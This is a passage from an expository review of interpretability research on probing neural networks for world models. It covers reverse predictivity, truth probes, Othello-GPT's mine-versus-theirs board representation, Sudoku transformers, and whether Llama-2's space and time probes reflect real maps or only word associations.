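They take this idea, called reverse predictivity, from work by Muzellec and Kar on comparing networks with brains. Suppose a network has two units that hold the two factors and 98 others that vary just as much for unrelated reasons. An ordinary probe scores a perfect 1, but the reverse score is 2/100, or 0.02. A low value can also result from asking too much, since two factors can fill only two directions of a space that may have hundreds. Kutluozen and colleagues prove a ceiling:

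R²ᵣₑᵥ ≤ (λ₁ + … + λᵣ) / (λ₁ + … + λ_d)

where r is the number of independent factors and the λs are the variances of the activations along their principal directions, from the largest to the smallest. They recommend reporting the reverse score as a share of this ceiling.

The second test, spectral concentration, shows whether the factors lie in the directions along which the activations vary most. The researcher takes the top r of these directions and averages the fraction of the variation in each that is linear in the factors. In the third test, transfer, the researcher fits a probe in one condition, such as drawings in one style, and scores it in another.

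One simulation used a random point in a square as the world state, so the state was fully known. The point was passed through 256 fixed random waves and then through a small network with 1,024 units per layer. One network was untrained. Two others were trained to output the point, one of them with a penalty on large weights. This penalty discourages storing a factor in a direction with little variation, because the readout would then need large weights to recover it.

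The ordinary R-squared was 1.000 for both trained networks and already close to 1 for untrained networks with about a hundred units. The reverse score was 0.99 for the network with the penalty, 0.78 for the one without, and about 0.2 for an untrained one. So networks with nearly the same ordinary R-squared differed greatly in how much of their activity was related to the point. The untrained network's 0.2 is probably partly due to its input, because a linear function of the point explained 25 per cent of the variance in the random waves.

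The other two tests were less decisive. Spectral concentration was 1.00 with the penalty, but it rose to 0.71 in an untrained network of this width. A probe fitted near the centre of the square and tested further out still had an R-squared of 0.89 on untrained activations. Wide random networks can apparently be mistaken for trained ones on these two tests as well, at least when the world is this simple.

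### Six vision models

Kutluozen and colleagues then drew 10,000 scenes with four people and two animals, once in an underwater style and once in a Western style, and tried to read the twelve position coordinates from six pretrained vision transformers. In each cell of the table, the first number is for the pretrained model and the second for an untrained copy:

| Model | R² | Reverse R² | Share of ceiling | Spectral concentration | Correlation across styles |
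|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv3, small | 0.86 / 0.45 | 0.26 / 0.02 | 0.38 / 0.04 | 0.27 / 0.03 | 0.47 / 0.09 |
| DINOv3, base | 0.91 / 0.66 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.31 / 0.04 | 0.26 / 0.03 | 0.46 / 0.10 |
| DINOv3, large | 0.91 / 0.74 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.05 | 0.24 / 0.02 | 0.48 / 0.06 |
| DINOv2 | 0.91 / 0.58 | 0.22 / 0.03 | 0.35 / 0.05 | 0.26 / 0.04 | 0.34 / 0.07 |
| DeiT | 0.89 / 0.55 | 0.19 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.23 / 0.02 | 0.26 / 0.02 |
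| CLIP | 0.87 / 0.45 | 0.17 / 0.02 | 0.27 / 0.04 | 0.21 / 0.02 | 0.34 / 0.31 |

A model can achieve much of a good probe score without any training. A linear probe on the untrained large DINOv3 model accounts for 74 per cent of the variance in the positions. This baseline also depends on how the ridge penalty is set. The untrained base model scored only 0.33 with a fixed penalty, but 0.66 with a penalty chosen by cross-validation. Using the lower figure as the baseline would have overstated the effect of training.

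On the reverse test, the pretrained models score far higher than their untrained copies but are still far from being linear world models. Positions account for between a quarter and two fifths of the variance that they could. Within the DINOv3 family, positions can be decoded slightly better from larger models but make up a smaller share of their activity, presumably because larger models also represent more about everything else. Kutluozen and colleagues regard the transfer between styles as the strongest sign that training produced real position directions. But the transfer was weak. Even with its output rescaled to the new style, the probe on the base DINOv3 model had an R-squared of only 0.16 in one direction and 0.31 in the other. For CLIP, the untrained copy transferred almost as well as the trained model.

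In another of their controls, a linear probe on the images themselves, shrunk to 32 by 32 pixels, had an R-squared of 0.995, higher than for any of the models. This is probably because each figure moves within its own lane, so particular pixels correspond to particular positions, much like a code with one unit per door. By the standard of Li, Viégas and Wattenberg, none of the six models has *learned* these positions. The pixels also reached 0.42 of their ceiling on the reverse test, higher than every model in the table. Part of the gap between trained and untrained models may therefore arise because an untrained network scrambles positions that were easy to read from the pixels.

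High reverse scores can also arise without any learning. On dSprites, a set of images that each show one simple shape, the untrained DINOv3 model had a reverse score of 0.61 and the pretrained one 0.09. The untrained network's activations varied along only about two directions, and most of that variation followed the shape's position and size. Kutluozen and colleagues conclude that passing their tests is necessary but not sufficient for a linear world model. On photographs of faces with forty labelled attributes, the results looked more like those for the drawn scenes. Pretrained models reached 0.28 to 0.36 of their ceiling, and untrained ones 0.07 to 0.11.

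A low score can also mislead, because a network can encode a factor faithfully along a curve. For example, a network might store only the hour, as a point on a circle, like the tip of a clock's hour hand. If the researcher numbers the hours from 1 to 12, the ordinary R-squared is 0.63 and the reverse is 0.31, even though the hour completely determines the activations. If the researcher instead describes the hour by the sine and cosine of its angle, both scores are 1. Kutluozen and colleagues acknowledge that curved encodings fail their tests. They also found that in two of six model-benchmark pairings, the way the factors were described determined whether the trained or the untrained network scored higher.

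A network can represent a factor without that factor dominating its activations. On Shea's account, representation depends on whether the network uses a state to succeed at its task, and it can do so whether the state accounts for 90 per cent of the variance or 1 per cent. A network that serves many purposes would plausibly give each factor only a small share. So a low reverse score counts against the claim that a network organises its activity around the researcher's factors, but not against the weaker claim that it represents them.

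### Failures that an average conceals

Even a probe that beats every baseline on average may fail in the cases that matter most. Yao, Polesello and colleagues (2026), in *The Perception-Physics Paradox*, looked for such failures using satellite images of tropical cyclones. Lower air pressure at a cyclone's centre means a stronger storm, but an infrared image shows only the clouds. Citing Cummins and Swoyer, they require activations to be structurally isomorphic to the physical state. This is roughly what Kutluozen and colleagues call a linear world model, but the same linear relation must also hold in every regime, from mild storms to extreme ones.

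In one study, researchers fitted linear probes to the activations of several pretrained vision models to predict the central pressure of storms from images. They kept all images of a storm in either the fitting or the test data, so that near-identical images taken three hours apart couldn't appear in both, and they balanced the numbers of moderate and intense storms. In every model family, the errors were larger for intense storms, those with a central pressure below 980 hectopascals. Two storms at 905 and 915 hectopascals can look almost the same from above, and the models gave them similar activations. As storms grew stronger, activations at similar pressures also varied along fewer directions, with a drop of around 60 per cent on one measure.

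The probes also made physically odd predictions. When clouds spread while the pressure stayed constant, their pressure estimates could shift by more than 30 hectopascals. At a given central pressure, storms near the equator should have faster winds than storms at higher latitudes. The probes misestimated this difference by about 20 per cent for moderate storms and 55 per cent for intense ones.

A more conventional test did not reveal the problem. Yao and colleagues held out all the storms reported by one meteorological agency, and the probes still performed well on them. Storms from a different agency occur in different places and are recorded by different people, but most are still moderate. Good performance on new data shows only that a probe can handle the particular ways those data differ from its training data.

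Harder images could explain part of this. Yao and colleagues trained an ordinary image network from scratch to predict pressure, and its mean error for intense storms was 0.4 standard deviations. Nonlinear probes on the strongest image model had errors of 0.47 and 0.50, which suggests that the images contained pressure information that was hard to get from the model's activations. But linear probes on two pretrained video models had errors of only 0.33 and 0.35 for intense storms, about 0.1 more than for moderate ones. These figures may be normalised slightly differently, but they make it hard to argue that pretraining in general destroys the pressure signal. The gap between moderate and intense storms is better supported than the collapse.

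### Truth in unfamiliar words

Similar doubts apply to probes for whether a statement is true. Several groups have found that a probe can separate true statements from false ones using a language model's activations, and some have hoped to use such probes to detect falsehoods. In *LLM Knowledge is Brittle*, Haller, Ibrahim and colleagues (2025) altered statements while trying to preserve their meaning. They added typos and stray punctuation, rearranged sentences into the word order of Yoda from *Star Wars*, and machine-translated them into French and Spanish. They tested ten models from four families, the largest with 70 billion parameters.

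A probe's score is the chance that it ranks a random true statement above a random false one, so guessing scores 0.5. On simple statements in their original form, both a linear and a nonlinear probe scored at least 0.96 for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. The scores fell as the wording became less like ordinary text, and they fell at similar rates for questions that the model answered correctly in a standard test. Translation lowered the scores more than one would expect from the probability the model assigned to the sentences.

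Haller and colleagues fitted new probes to the altered statements each time, so the probe alone can't explain a drop in score. A drop means that true and false statements had become harder to separate in the activations. The reliability of the model's own answers about whether a statement was true fell even more steeply. Some of this may come from the alterations themselves, because a typo in a name can remove the fact that makes a statement true, and then no model could recover it. Haller and colleagues conclude that the models' knowledge is shallow, which is plausible for translation into French but much less clear for heavy typos.

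Refitting the probes also changes the interpretation of an earlier failure. Levinstein and Herrmann found that nonlinear truth probes failed on negated versions of the statements they were fitted on, such as "Paris is not the capital of France". When Haller and colleagues fitted a nonlinear probe to negated statements, it separated true from false as well as before. The activations still distinguished true negated statements from false ones, and the old probe had picked up something that correlated with truth only in the original statements.

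## How a linear probe can miss a state that is represented

Linear probes failed to find a board state that the Othello network was using. This failure resembles the truth probe's failure on negated statements, but it is better understood.

Li and colleagues trained one version of the network on about 140,000 championship games and another on 20 million synthetic games made of random legal moves. The championship version's top-ranked move was illegal 5.17 per cent of the time, compared with 0.01 per cent for the synthetic version and 93.29 per cent for an untrained copy. Memorisation can't explain the synthetic version's low error rate, because a network trained without any games that began with C5, one of Black's four possible opening moves, still chose an illegal move only 0.02 per cent of the time.

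They then fitted both kinds of probe after each of the eight layers. These are the lowest error rates that each kind reached at any layer, in per cent:

| Network | Linear probe | Nonlinear probe |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.7 | 25.4 |
| Championship | 23.6 | 9.4 |
| Synthetic | 20.4 | 1.7 |

The linear probes performed even worse than their error rates suggest. About 47 per cent of the squares in these data are occupied, so a probe that identified every empty square correctly but assigned disc colours at random would be wrong about 23.5 per cent of the time. The best linear probe's error rate was only three percentage points lower.

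The interventions showed that the nonlinear probe had found something the network used. To change the colour of one disc, Li and colleagues adjusted the activations in small steps until the probe's output matched the new board. They repeated this at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited activations. In one example, the layer after the first edit changed the disc back. To score the network's predictions, they took its top N moves, where N was the number of legal moves on the edited board, and counted both the illegal moves among them and the legal moves left out. Over 1,000 positions that can arise in play, the average was 0.12 errors, compared with 2.68 without the edit. Each wrong move counts twice, so 0.12 errors is about one wrong move in every 17 positions. On 1,000 boards that no legal game can reach, the average was 0.06. They concluded that the network's representation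 of the board was nonlinear "in an essential way".

### Mine and theirs

In *Actually, Othello-GPT Has A Linear Emergent World Representation*, Nanda describes how he reached a different conclusion. He found a neuron that fired on odd-numbered moves when D1 was white and E2 was black, and on even-numbered moves when D1 was black and E2 was white. The network predicts moves for both players in turn, so the neuron was responding to whose discs they were relative to the current player, regardless of colour.

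A little algebra shows why this matters to a linear probe. Let c be 1 for a black disc and −1 for a white one, let t be 1 when Black is to move and −1 when White is, and let m be 1 when the disc belongs to the player to move and −1 when it doesn't. Then

c = m × t

Suppose the activations represent m, whether a disc is mine or theirs, along one direction and t, whose turn it is, along another. A linear probe can classify discs as mine or theirs by reading m, but to classify them as black or white it would need the product of m and t, which no weighted sum can compute. A disc that stays black all game is mine, then theirs, then mine again, so over many positions the black discs have the same average m as the white ones. The black-or-white probe can therefore detect that a disc is there but can do little more than guess its colour. Nanda suspected that the nonlinear probe had succeeded by reading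 m and t and combining them itself.

He tested the idea by fitting a linear probe on odd-numbered moves only. The value of t is constant on those moves, so the two ways of labelling the discs coincide, and the probe was almost perfect. It also worked reasonably well on even-numbered moves once he flipped its answers.

In *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023) found that linear probes reached 99.6 per cent accuracy at the best layer when the labels were mine, yours and empty, compared with 75 per cent when they were black, white and empty. The reported accuracy for probes on an untrained network, 34 to 37 per cent, is a poor baseline because a probe could score higher by always answering "empty". *Linear Latent World Models in Simple Transformers* (2023) found that a linear probe succeeds even on a single-layer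 Othello network.

The new probe also made interventions much simpler. Instead of adjusting the activations step by step, Nanda and colleagues added a multiple of one probe direction v:

x′ = x + αv

Flipping discs this way left an average of 0.10 errors, slightly fewer than the earlier method. Erasing a disc by pushing along the "empty" direction left 0.02 errors, compared with 2.73 with no edit. Changing the predictions reliably still required editing several layers. Some of the network's attention components attend only to the current player's past moves and others only to the opponent's, which suggests how the network determines whose disc is whose.

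Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, measured how much of the board can be predicted without working out any flips. Garg gave a decoder facts such as who had played on a square and how long ago, but not the network's activations. It identified about 80 per cent of squares correctly. The linear black/white probe scored 74 per cent on the same games, so its score is no evidence that the network tracks flips. The linear mine/theirs probe scored 98.6 per cent, which closed 92 per cent of the gap between the decoder's score and a perfect one. A nonlinear black/white probe closed 45 per cent of that gap. Garg fitted the probes on only about 4,700 positions per square, and the nonlinear one would probably have done better with more. With this little data, switching to mine/theirs labels helped more than using a nonlinear probe.

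On an account like Shea's, the first linear probe may have missed a representation of whether each disc is mine or theirs, rather than a representation of its colour. Swapping the colours of all the discs and the player to move leaves the legal moves unchanged, so the network can determine its moves from m alone. The states that guide those moves then represent that a disc is mine or theirs. Colour can be recovered from m and t together, but the network may not use it. The probe failed to find a board that was represented because the researchers had described that board by colour, which the network didn't need.

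This result matters for the linear representation hypothesis, which says that networks represent features as directions in activation space. The first Othello experiment looked like a counterexample. Nanda reports that the researcher Chris Olah had predicted that the nonlinear probe computed its answer from simpler linear features, whereas Martin Wattenberg, who worked on both Othello papers, had thought the representation was genuinely nonlinear. Olah's prediction deserves some credit because it succeeded when earlier results pointed the other way, but it concerned one small network, and Nanda himself calls the evidence moderate.

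### Local rules, chess and seven more models

The mine/theirs directions also helped explain what individual neurons do. Nanda found that the neuron from his first clue seems to fire when C0 is empty, D1 is theirs and E2 is mine. (He numbers columns from 0.) These squares lie on a diagonal, so a disc placed on C0 would trap the one on D1, which makes C0 a legal move. *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (2025) looks for such neurons and describes them with decision trees, which are short chains of yes-or-no conditions. In 2024 Lin and colleagues called the network a bag of heuristics.

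A network that uses many local rules can also represent the board, because the rules need inputs, and the rule for C0 uses the states of three squares. But the rules are evidence against the network always computing the whole board before using it to choose moves. Nanda and colleagues found that, from about the middle of the game, the correct moves often appeared at an earlier layer than the correct board, and this became more common towards the end. The pattern remained when they accounted for the possibility that the network needs only some of the squares. Yet editing the represented board in late positions changed the moves as expected, with 0.112 errors compared with 1.988. The network probably uses both the board and some shortcuts.

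Researchers have found similar representations in chess. Toshniwal and colleagues (2021) trained language models on chess games and inferred from the predicted moves that the models were tracking the board. Karvonen (2024) used linear probes to recover the board state from a chess-playing model, along with an estimate of the players' skill, which is not part of the board state. The board state should be easier to recover in chess than in Othello because, with a few exceptions such as castling, the piece on a chess square is the last one that moved there, whereas an Othello move can change discs several squares away. A baseline like Garg's, which gives a decoder the recent history of each square, would therefore be harder to beat in chess.

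Yuan and Søgaard objected that probes don't show how a model's information is arranged overall. After training on all the synthetic data, each of their seven models had an error rate below 0.1 per cent when predicting the next move, whether or not it had first learned from ordinary text. The rate rose to between 2.8 and 6.2 per cent when the models had to produce two moves in succession. The researchers also gave two models the same games and fitted a linear map from one model's activations to the other's. One version used matched examples from 1,000 games. The other used no matched examples; they trained a second network to tell mapped activations from real ones, and adjusted the map until the network could no longer do so. They report accuracies of up to 99 per cent for this second version.

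The agreement, though impressive, comes from the final layer, just before each model scores the possible moves. Those scores are weighted sums of the final activations, so two models that score the same moves similarly will have much in common at that layer, up to a linear map, even if they compute the scores in quite different ways. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard for an emergent world model, this is close to the trivial case.

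Some inconclusive evidence suggests that the states for D3 and D4 are close together. Li and colleagues plotted the weights of their probes as points, one for each square, and joined neighbouring squares with lines. For the trained networks, the result looked somewhat like the board. But the untrained network also produced a jumbled grid, and the pattern could arise simply because neighbouring squares tend to have related states. Yuan and Søgaard's plots of the moves also suggest a spatial layout, but they are open to the same doubts.

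### Rows, columns and boxes

In Othello, the square is such an obvious unit that researchers had little reason to question it. In *Transformers Linearly Represent Highly Structured World Models*, Kniazev and Fijalkow (2026) studied Sudoku, where the obvious unit turned out to be the wrong one. A Sudoku puzzle is a nine-by-nine grid in which each row, each column and each of nine three-by-three boxes must contain the digits 1 to 9. They trained an eight-layer transformer on written-out solutions to 2.7 million puzzles, including wrong guesses and backtracking. It solved 97.5 per cent of new puzzles.

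Linear probes for the digit in each cell, fitted to the activations at the marker that ends the list of clues, levelled off at about 80 per cent accuracy. Probes for whether a digit was still a candidate for a cell were perfect in the middle layers. A digit is a candidate if it doesn't yet appear in the cell's row, column or box. Probes for whether a given digit appeared in a given row, column or box were also perfect in those layers.

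The candidate probes follow from the others. For a given cell and digit, let r, k and b be 1 if the digit is present in the cell's row, column and box, and 0 otherwise. The digit is a candidate when

r + k + b = 0

which a weighted sum with a threshold can detect. The same three numbers don't determine what a cell contains. If there are 5s at row 1, column 7, at row 8, column 1 and at row 2, column 2, then the cell at row 1, column 1 has a 5 in its row, its column and its box, but is still empty.

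An accuracy of 80 per cent could mean that the network partly stores the individual cells, but it could equally be a by-product of information about the rows, columns and boxes. If each of these groups holds three digits, the digit in a filled cell is present in all three groups the cell belongs to. Any other digit has a chance of roughly (2/8)³, or 1 in 64, of being in all three, so in about seven filled cells out of eight the right digit is the only possibility. A probe could therefore identify most filled cells correctly from r + k + b, even if the activations at that marker held nothing else about individual cells. The clues may still be available in the activations at earlier tokens, where the network could look them up, but these probes read only one position.

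The geometry fits this explanation well. Suppose that, for each digit, every row, column and box has its own direction, that these directions are orthogonal and equal in length, and that the direction for a candidate combines the three that apply. Then the cosine between two cells' directions for the same digit should be 1/3 if the cells share one group, 2/3 if they share two, and 0 if they share none. In the sixth layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow measured averages of about 0.33 for cells that share one group and 0.65 for cells that share two, and values near 0 for cells that share none.

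So the shared structure is mainly that of the rules. The cells at row 3, column 3 and row 4, column 4 touch at a corner, but they share no row, column or box, and their directions are nearly unrelated. The cell at row 3, column 9 is much further from the first cell, but the two share a row and therefore part of their directions. If the directions mapped the layout of the grid, the touching cells would have the more similar directions. The rules can't be separated from the grid entirely, since rows and columns are features of both. The later layers also aren't organised only by rules. In the last layer, Kniazev and Fijalkow found 91 neurons that each fire when one particular cell has a single candidate left, and every cell has at least one such neuron.

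To test whether the network uses the row, column and box directions, the researchers edited these directions to indicate that the digit it was about to place was already present in all three groups. The network's top prediction changed in 99 per cent of cases. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the same edit changed the top prediction in 95 to 99 per cent of cases at the earliest layers too, before the stable directions had formed. A puzzle often has several acceptable next placements, so a small disturbance may be enough to change the top prediction. The change in the original placement's score is more informative. It fell by 9 to 15 points at the first three layers tested and by 22 to 25 at the next three. Disabling single components gave more specific evidence. For example, when the researchers disabled an attention component that specialises in one box, illegal placements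 in that box scored higher, while those in a comparison box scored slightly lower.

The study also shows how a badly set threshold can make a good probe fail. The researchers fitted their probes at the end of the clues and then applied them, unchanged, as the grid filled up. The share of exactly right answers fell towards zero, but the probes from layers 4 to 7 still ranked nearly every case in which a digit was present above every case in which it was absent. Only the threshold was wrong, because the researchers had set it on grids where most digits were missing. Anyone who looked only at accuracy would have wrongly concluded that the network stopped representing the state of the puzzle while solving it.

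### Circles, helices and magnitudes

In Othello and Sudoku, better labels revealed directions that a linear probe could read. Some encodings span more than one direction. In *Not All Language Model Features Are One-Dimensionally Linear*, Engels, Michaud and colleagues (2024) looked for such encodings with sparse autoencoders, which rewrite each activation vector as a sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. They grouped similar directions and plotted each group's contribution to the activations. In some plots, the days of the week or the months of the year lay in order around a circle.

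A linear probe that predicts the days as numbers would do badly on such a circle, as it would with the hours on a clock face. One that treats the days as seven categories would identify all of them, because each point lies furthest out in its own direction, but neither probe's score would reveal the circle. To test whether language models use the circle, the researchers asked them questions such as which day comes two days after Monday. When the researchers moved the activations to another day's place on the circle, the models' answers changed accordingly.

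Numbers seem to combine circles with a line. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, examined how three language models represent the whole numbers from 0 to 99. They looked for repeating patterns in the activations and found periods such as 2, 5, 10 and 100, along with a part that grows steadily. With one period T, this gives a helix:

h(a) = C (a, cos(2πa/T), sin(2πa/T))

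where C is a fitted matrix that places the helix in the activation space. For a period of 10, the circular part repeats with the last digit, while the first term keeps track of size. The researchers tested the helix by substituting their fitted curve for the real activations and checking how far the models' answers to additions survived. Here the danger is a probe that succeeds. A linear probe for the size of a number could score very well by reading the steady part, and nobody would learn from it about the circles that the models also use to add.

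The clearest counterexample to a strict linear hypothesis comes from recurrent networks, which read a sequence one token at a time and carry everything forward in a single vector. Csordás, Potts and colleagues (2024), in *Recurrent Neural Networks Learn to Store and Generate Sequences using Non-Linear Representations*, trained such networks to repeat a sequence of tokens. The smallest ones stored the token at each position by order of magnitude, somewhat like the digits of a decimal. As a simplified case, take three tokens that are each 1 or −1, and store them in one number:

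h = s₁ + 0.1s₂ + 0.01s₃

The sign of h gives the first token. When the second token is positive, h is near −0.9 or 1.1, and when it is negative, h is near −1.1 or 0.9, so no single threshold separates the two cases. A linear probe can therefore get the second token right at most 75 per cent of the time, and the third at most 62.5 per cent. All the tokens can still be recovered from h. Once we know the first token, we can subtract it, multiply the remainder by ten and read the second from the sign of the result.

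Csordás and colleagues built a probe that learns the scale for each position, and used it to predict and change tokens. Their interventions indicated that the smallest networks had only this layered code, while larger ones developed linear representations. This refutes the claim that networks represent everything as directions. It doesn't establish how common such codes are in large transformers, though the trend with size suggests they may be rarer in networks with more capacity.

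### What a failed probe rules out

These cases are a reason to try nonlinear probes. If Li and colleagues had used only linear ones, they might well have concluded that the Othello network did not represent the board. In other work, switching to nonlinear probes has not changed the overall pattern of results. Yang, Jian and colleagues (2026), in *How Do LLMs and VLMs Understand Viewpoint Rotation Without Vision?*, gave models text descriptions of someone turning around in a room and asked what the person would see at the end. Linear probes recovered each turn with more than 99 per cent accuracy in most layers, but did much worse on the direction the person ended up facing. Nonlinear probes scored higher, but a model trained on images as well as text still did better than a text-only one, and its accuracy still rose until about layer 20 and then fell.

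This supports using linear probes to compare models or layers. It gives less support to the claim that the models struggle to encode the final direction, because that claim depends on how high the scores are, and nonlinear probes scored higher. The final direction is also the kind of fact a linear probe might miss, because it depends on the sum of all the turns, which wraps around at 360 degrees, and a model could track it relative to something other than the starting point.

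A nonlinear probe that succeeds where a linear one fails is probably most useful as a clue that there is something to look for. The probe may be computing part of the answer itself, as seems to have happened in Othello. The search for better labels needs some discipline, because anyone who tries enough of them may eventually find a set that fits. Nanda got his labels from a neuron's behaviour, and they then passed a separate test when edits along the new directions changed the model's moves. He and his colleagues also warn that what counts as linear can depend on the observer. In a network that computes gravity, for example, a neuron might hold the square of the distance between two objects, which is the quantity Newton's law uses. That neuron could be described as representing distance nonlinearly or squared distance linearly.

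A linear probe and a neuron in the next layer both start from a weighted sum of the activations, apart from some rescaling. So if a probe fitted well on enough data can't separate black discs on D3 from white ones, no single neuron in that layer can respond to a black disc on D3 on both players' turns. The network would have to combine several neurons first. The failed probe therefore shows that the next step can't easily use the state, but as Kniazev and Fijalkow put it, an imperfect probe doesn't rule out that the network encodes the same concept at a different level of abstraction.

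A researcher who wanted to argue that a network doesn't represent a fact at all would need to show that nonlinear probes also fail, at every layer and token where the network might store it. Even that wouldn't be conclusive if the network's behaviour still depended on the fact. For example, an Othello network that plays legal moves in games it has never seen must have information about the colours of the relevant discs, even if the probes don't find it.

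## Whether the recovered structure belongs to the world or to the text

The moves of an Othello game determine the colour of every disc, but a language model's training text doesn't determine Lima's location in the same way, because people seldom write down coordinates and some of what they write is wrong. If a probe can still predict Lima's latitude from a model's activations, the model may have something like a map, or it may have only a record of which words tend to appear with "Lima", from which a probe can estimate roughly where the city is.

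### A map and a timeline in Llama-2

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from language models. They collected six lists of names, each between about 20,000 and 40,000 entries long. Three were of places, and the others were of historical figures, of songs, films and books, and of *New York Times* headlines. They ran each name through Llama-2, a family of models from Meta, and recorded the activations at the name's last token. They then fitted linear probes with a ridge penalty to predict latitude and longitude, or a date. These are the R² scores on names that the probes weren't fitted on, at 60 per cent of the way through the layers:

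| Names | 7 billion parameters, linear | 70 billion, linear | 70 billion, nonlinear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places, world | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.93 |
| Places, United States | 0.80 | 0.86 | 0.87 |
| Places, New York City | 0.22 | 0.36 | 0.31 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books | 0.79 | 0.89 | 0.88 |
| Headlines | 0.56 | 0.75 | 0.74 |

The probes' scores rose through the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Nonlinear probes did hardly any better, so Gurnee and Tegmark concluded that the models represent space and time linearly. They took these results as evidence that language models learn something coherent that reflects the real world, rather than a mass of superficial statistics. They think the models have the basic ingredients of a world model, though not yet a model of causes and change.

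Gurnee and Tegmark also recognised that the geography could come from the probe rather than the model. If the model had one direction for each country and nothing else about location, a probe could still score well by assigning each direction the coordinates of that country's centre. So they left out one country at a time when fitting the probe, then tested it on that country. Their error for each place was the share of places whose predicted positions were closer to its true position than its own prediction was. Guessing would give 0.5. For the largest model, the error rose from 0.07 to 0.16 when the country was left out. The probe tended to put the missing countries in the right direction from the others but at the wrong coordinates. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence for a map, because a hierarchy of regions that cut across borders could also produce it. Leaving out a century made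 almost no difference to the error for historical figures, which would not have happened if the model had an unrelated direction for each century.

They also found single neurons that track place or time. Holding one such neuron in the smallest model at different values changed the model's prediction of the decade in which a famous song, film or book appeared.

### The same probes on fixed word vectors

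Texts about two Peruvian towns are likely to mention the same language, currency and neighbouring places. Texts about people who died in the same century tend to share events and vocabulary. In *World Properties without World Models*, Barenholtz (2026) asked how well a probe could do using only these associations, without a language model. He used static word embeddings, which give each word one vector computed from the words that occur near it in a large body of text, so "sharp" has the same vector in "a sharp pain" as in "a sharp suit". He represented each name by averaging the vectors of its words, which discards their order.

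These averages gave an R² of 0.50 to 0.59 for places and 0.42 to 0.57 for year of death on Gurnee and Tegmark's own lists, with their split between fitting and test data. The published scores for the Llama-2 models were 0.88 to 0.91 for places and 0.79 to 0.84 for year of death. Barenholtz also probed the smallest Llama-2 and another language model, Pythia-2.8B, himself. The table covers only names that contain a word in GloVe, one of the three sets of static vectors, so its figures differ slightly from the ranges above. Cells with two numbers give latitude and longitude.

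| | R², places | R², year of death | Correlation within countries | Correlation within centuries |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GloVe | 0.47 / 0.53 | 0.50 | 0.06 / 0.05 | 0.05 |
| Word2Vec | 0.54 / 0.57 | 0.42 | 0.08 / 0.06 | 0.05 |
| Pythia-2.8B | 0.76 / 0.79 | 0.70 | 0.20 / 0.12 | 0.10 |
| Llama-2-7B | 0.88 / 0.88 | 0.78 | 0.35 / 0.23 | 0.12 |
| Average of the true country or century | 0.96 / 0.97 | 1.00 | – | – |

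More than half of Llama-2's score was therefore available from word associations. That much was also available from Llama-2's own input vectors, which gave 0.53 and 0.60 for places and 0.52 for year of death when averaged over a name's tokens. By Li, Viégas and Wattenberg's standard, only what the layers add to these scores counts as learned.

If we knew only each place's country and always guessed the average position of places in that country, our R² would be 0.96 or 0.97 (last row of the table), well above Llama-2's. This suggests that most of the advantage of Llama-2's layers over the word vectors comes from putting places in the right country and people in the right century, which richer word associations would help with. A map should also get the order of places within a country right, and every representation did poorly at that.

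However, the poor order within centuries is weaker evidence than it seems, because this test makes it hard to distinguish an imprecise timeline from a set of unordered centuries. Llama-2's median error for year of death was 95 years. If a model had a genuine timeline but placed people on it with random errors of that size, its predictions within a single century would correlate with the true dates at only about 0.2, not far above the 0.12 that Barenholtz measured.

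For places, another of his analyses favours the map. He removed from Llama-2's activations everything that a linear function could predict from the country, and fitted a new probe to what was left. The correlation within countries rose to 0.55 for latitude and 0.53 for longitude. The original probe had presumably concentrated on telling countries apart, because nearly all the variance lies between them. When Barenholtz also removed whatever the static vectors could predict beyond the country, the correlations fell to 0.46 and 0.39. So Llama-2 has a good deal of information about where in a country a place is, and much of it is not linearly available from word vectors. (The old doubt can return one level down, since a model might know only which state or province a place belongs to.)

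Barenholtz then held out whole continents, a harder test than holding out single countries, as Gurnee and Tegmark did. Every representation did worse than guessing the average position. When the Americas were held out, Llama-2's median error in longitude was about 153 degrees. When whole periods of history were held out, R² was 0.19 for Llama-2, 0.11 for Pythia and below zero for the static vectors. The language models thus have a small advantage over static vectors on held-out periods and no meaningful advantage on held-out continents.

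When Llama-2 processes a name, it works out which place or person the name refers to, among other things. To isolate this step, Barenholtz used vectors for Wikipedia articles instead of words. Each vector is still fixed, and was trained only on the words around links to the article and on the articles it is linked with. On the names that have such a vector, the R² was 0.79 for places and 0.80 for year of death, compared with about 0.9 and 0.82 for Llama-2 and about 0.79 and 0.74 for Pythia. This closes most of the gap, but R² overstates how accurately the article vectors locate places. Their median error was 2,448 kilometres, compared with 1,192 for Pythia and 758 for Llama-2.

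Some of the words behind these results are easy to interpret. Names of eastern places have vectors closer to those of British spellings such as "organising", names of western places are closer to "ucla" and "purdue", and names of southern places are closer to "dengue". No single word gives a coordinate, but a weighted sum of many such similarities approximates one.

Barenholtz found much the same with claims about inner states. Tagliabue and colleagues had reported that a direction in the activations of 25 models separates descriptions of pain from matched controls. The models ranked a painful sentence above a control with a probability of 0.91 to 1.00, compared with 0.85 to 0.88 for averaged word vectors. Sofroniew and colleagues had tried to rule out a verbal explanation for emotion directions by having a model write stories that never name the emotion. But a story about a desperate man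 can leave out "desperate" and still mention his arrest and job loss. On stories written to the same instructions, word vectors scored 0.84 to 0.88.

Barenholtz claims only that a high score on new names doesn't distinguish a representation of the world from associations among words, not that language models lack models of the world. The language models' advantage might come from a more sophisticated record of associations or from something different in kind, and he says his comparisons can't fully separate the two. The largest model he tested has 7 billion parameters. The article vectors also have a head start, because each one already belongs to a single identified place, and they come from Wikipedia, which supplied the lists. His claim seems right, and it also applies to recent work. Feuerstein, Klimkowski and colleagues (2026), in *Recovering Temporal and Geographic Signals from Language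 Model Embeddings*, put American presidents' speeches in rough chronological order by projecting their embeddings onto an axis from early speeches to late ones, and count this as further evidence of grounded representations. But speeches from neighbouring years share topics and names, and the study's control, an axis built from randomly chosen texts, tests only for noise.

### How word counts produce circles, lines and maps

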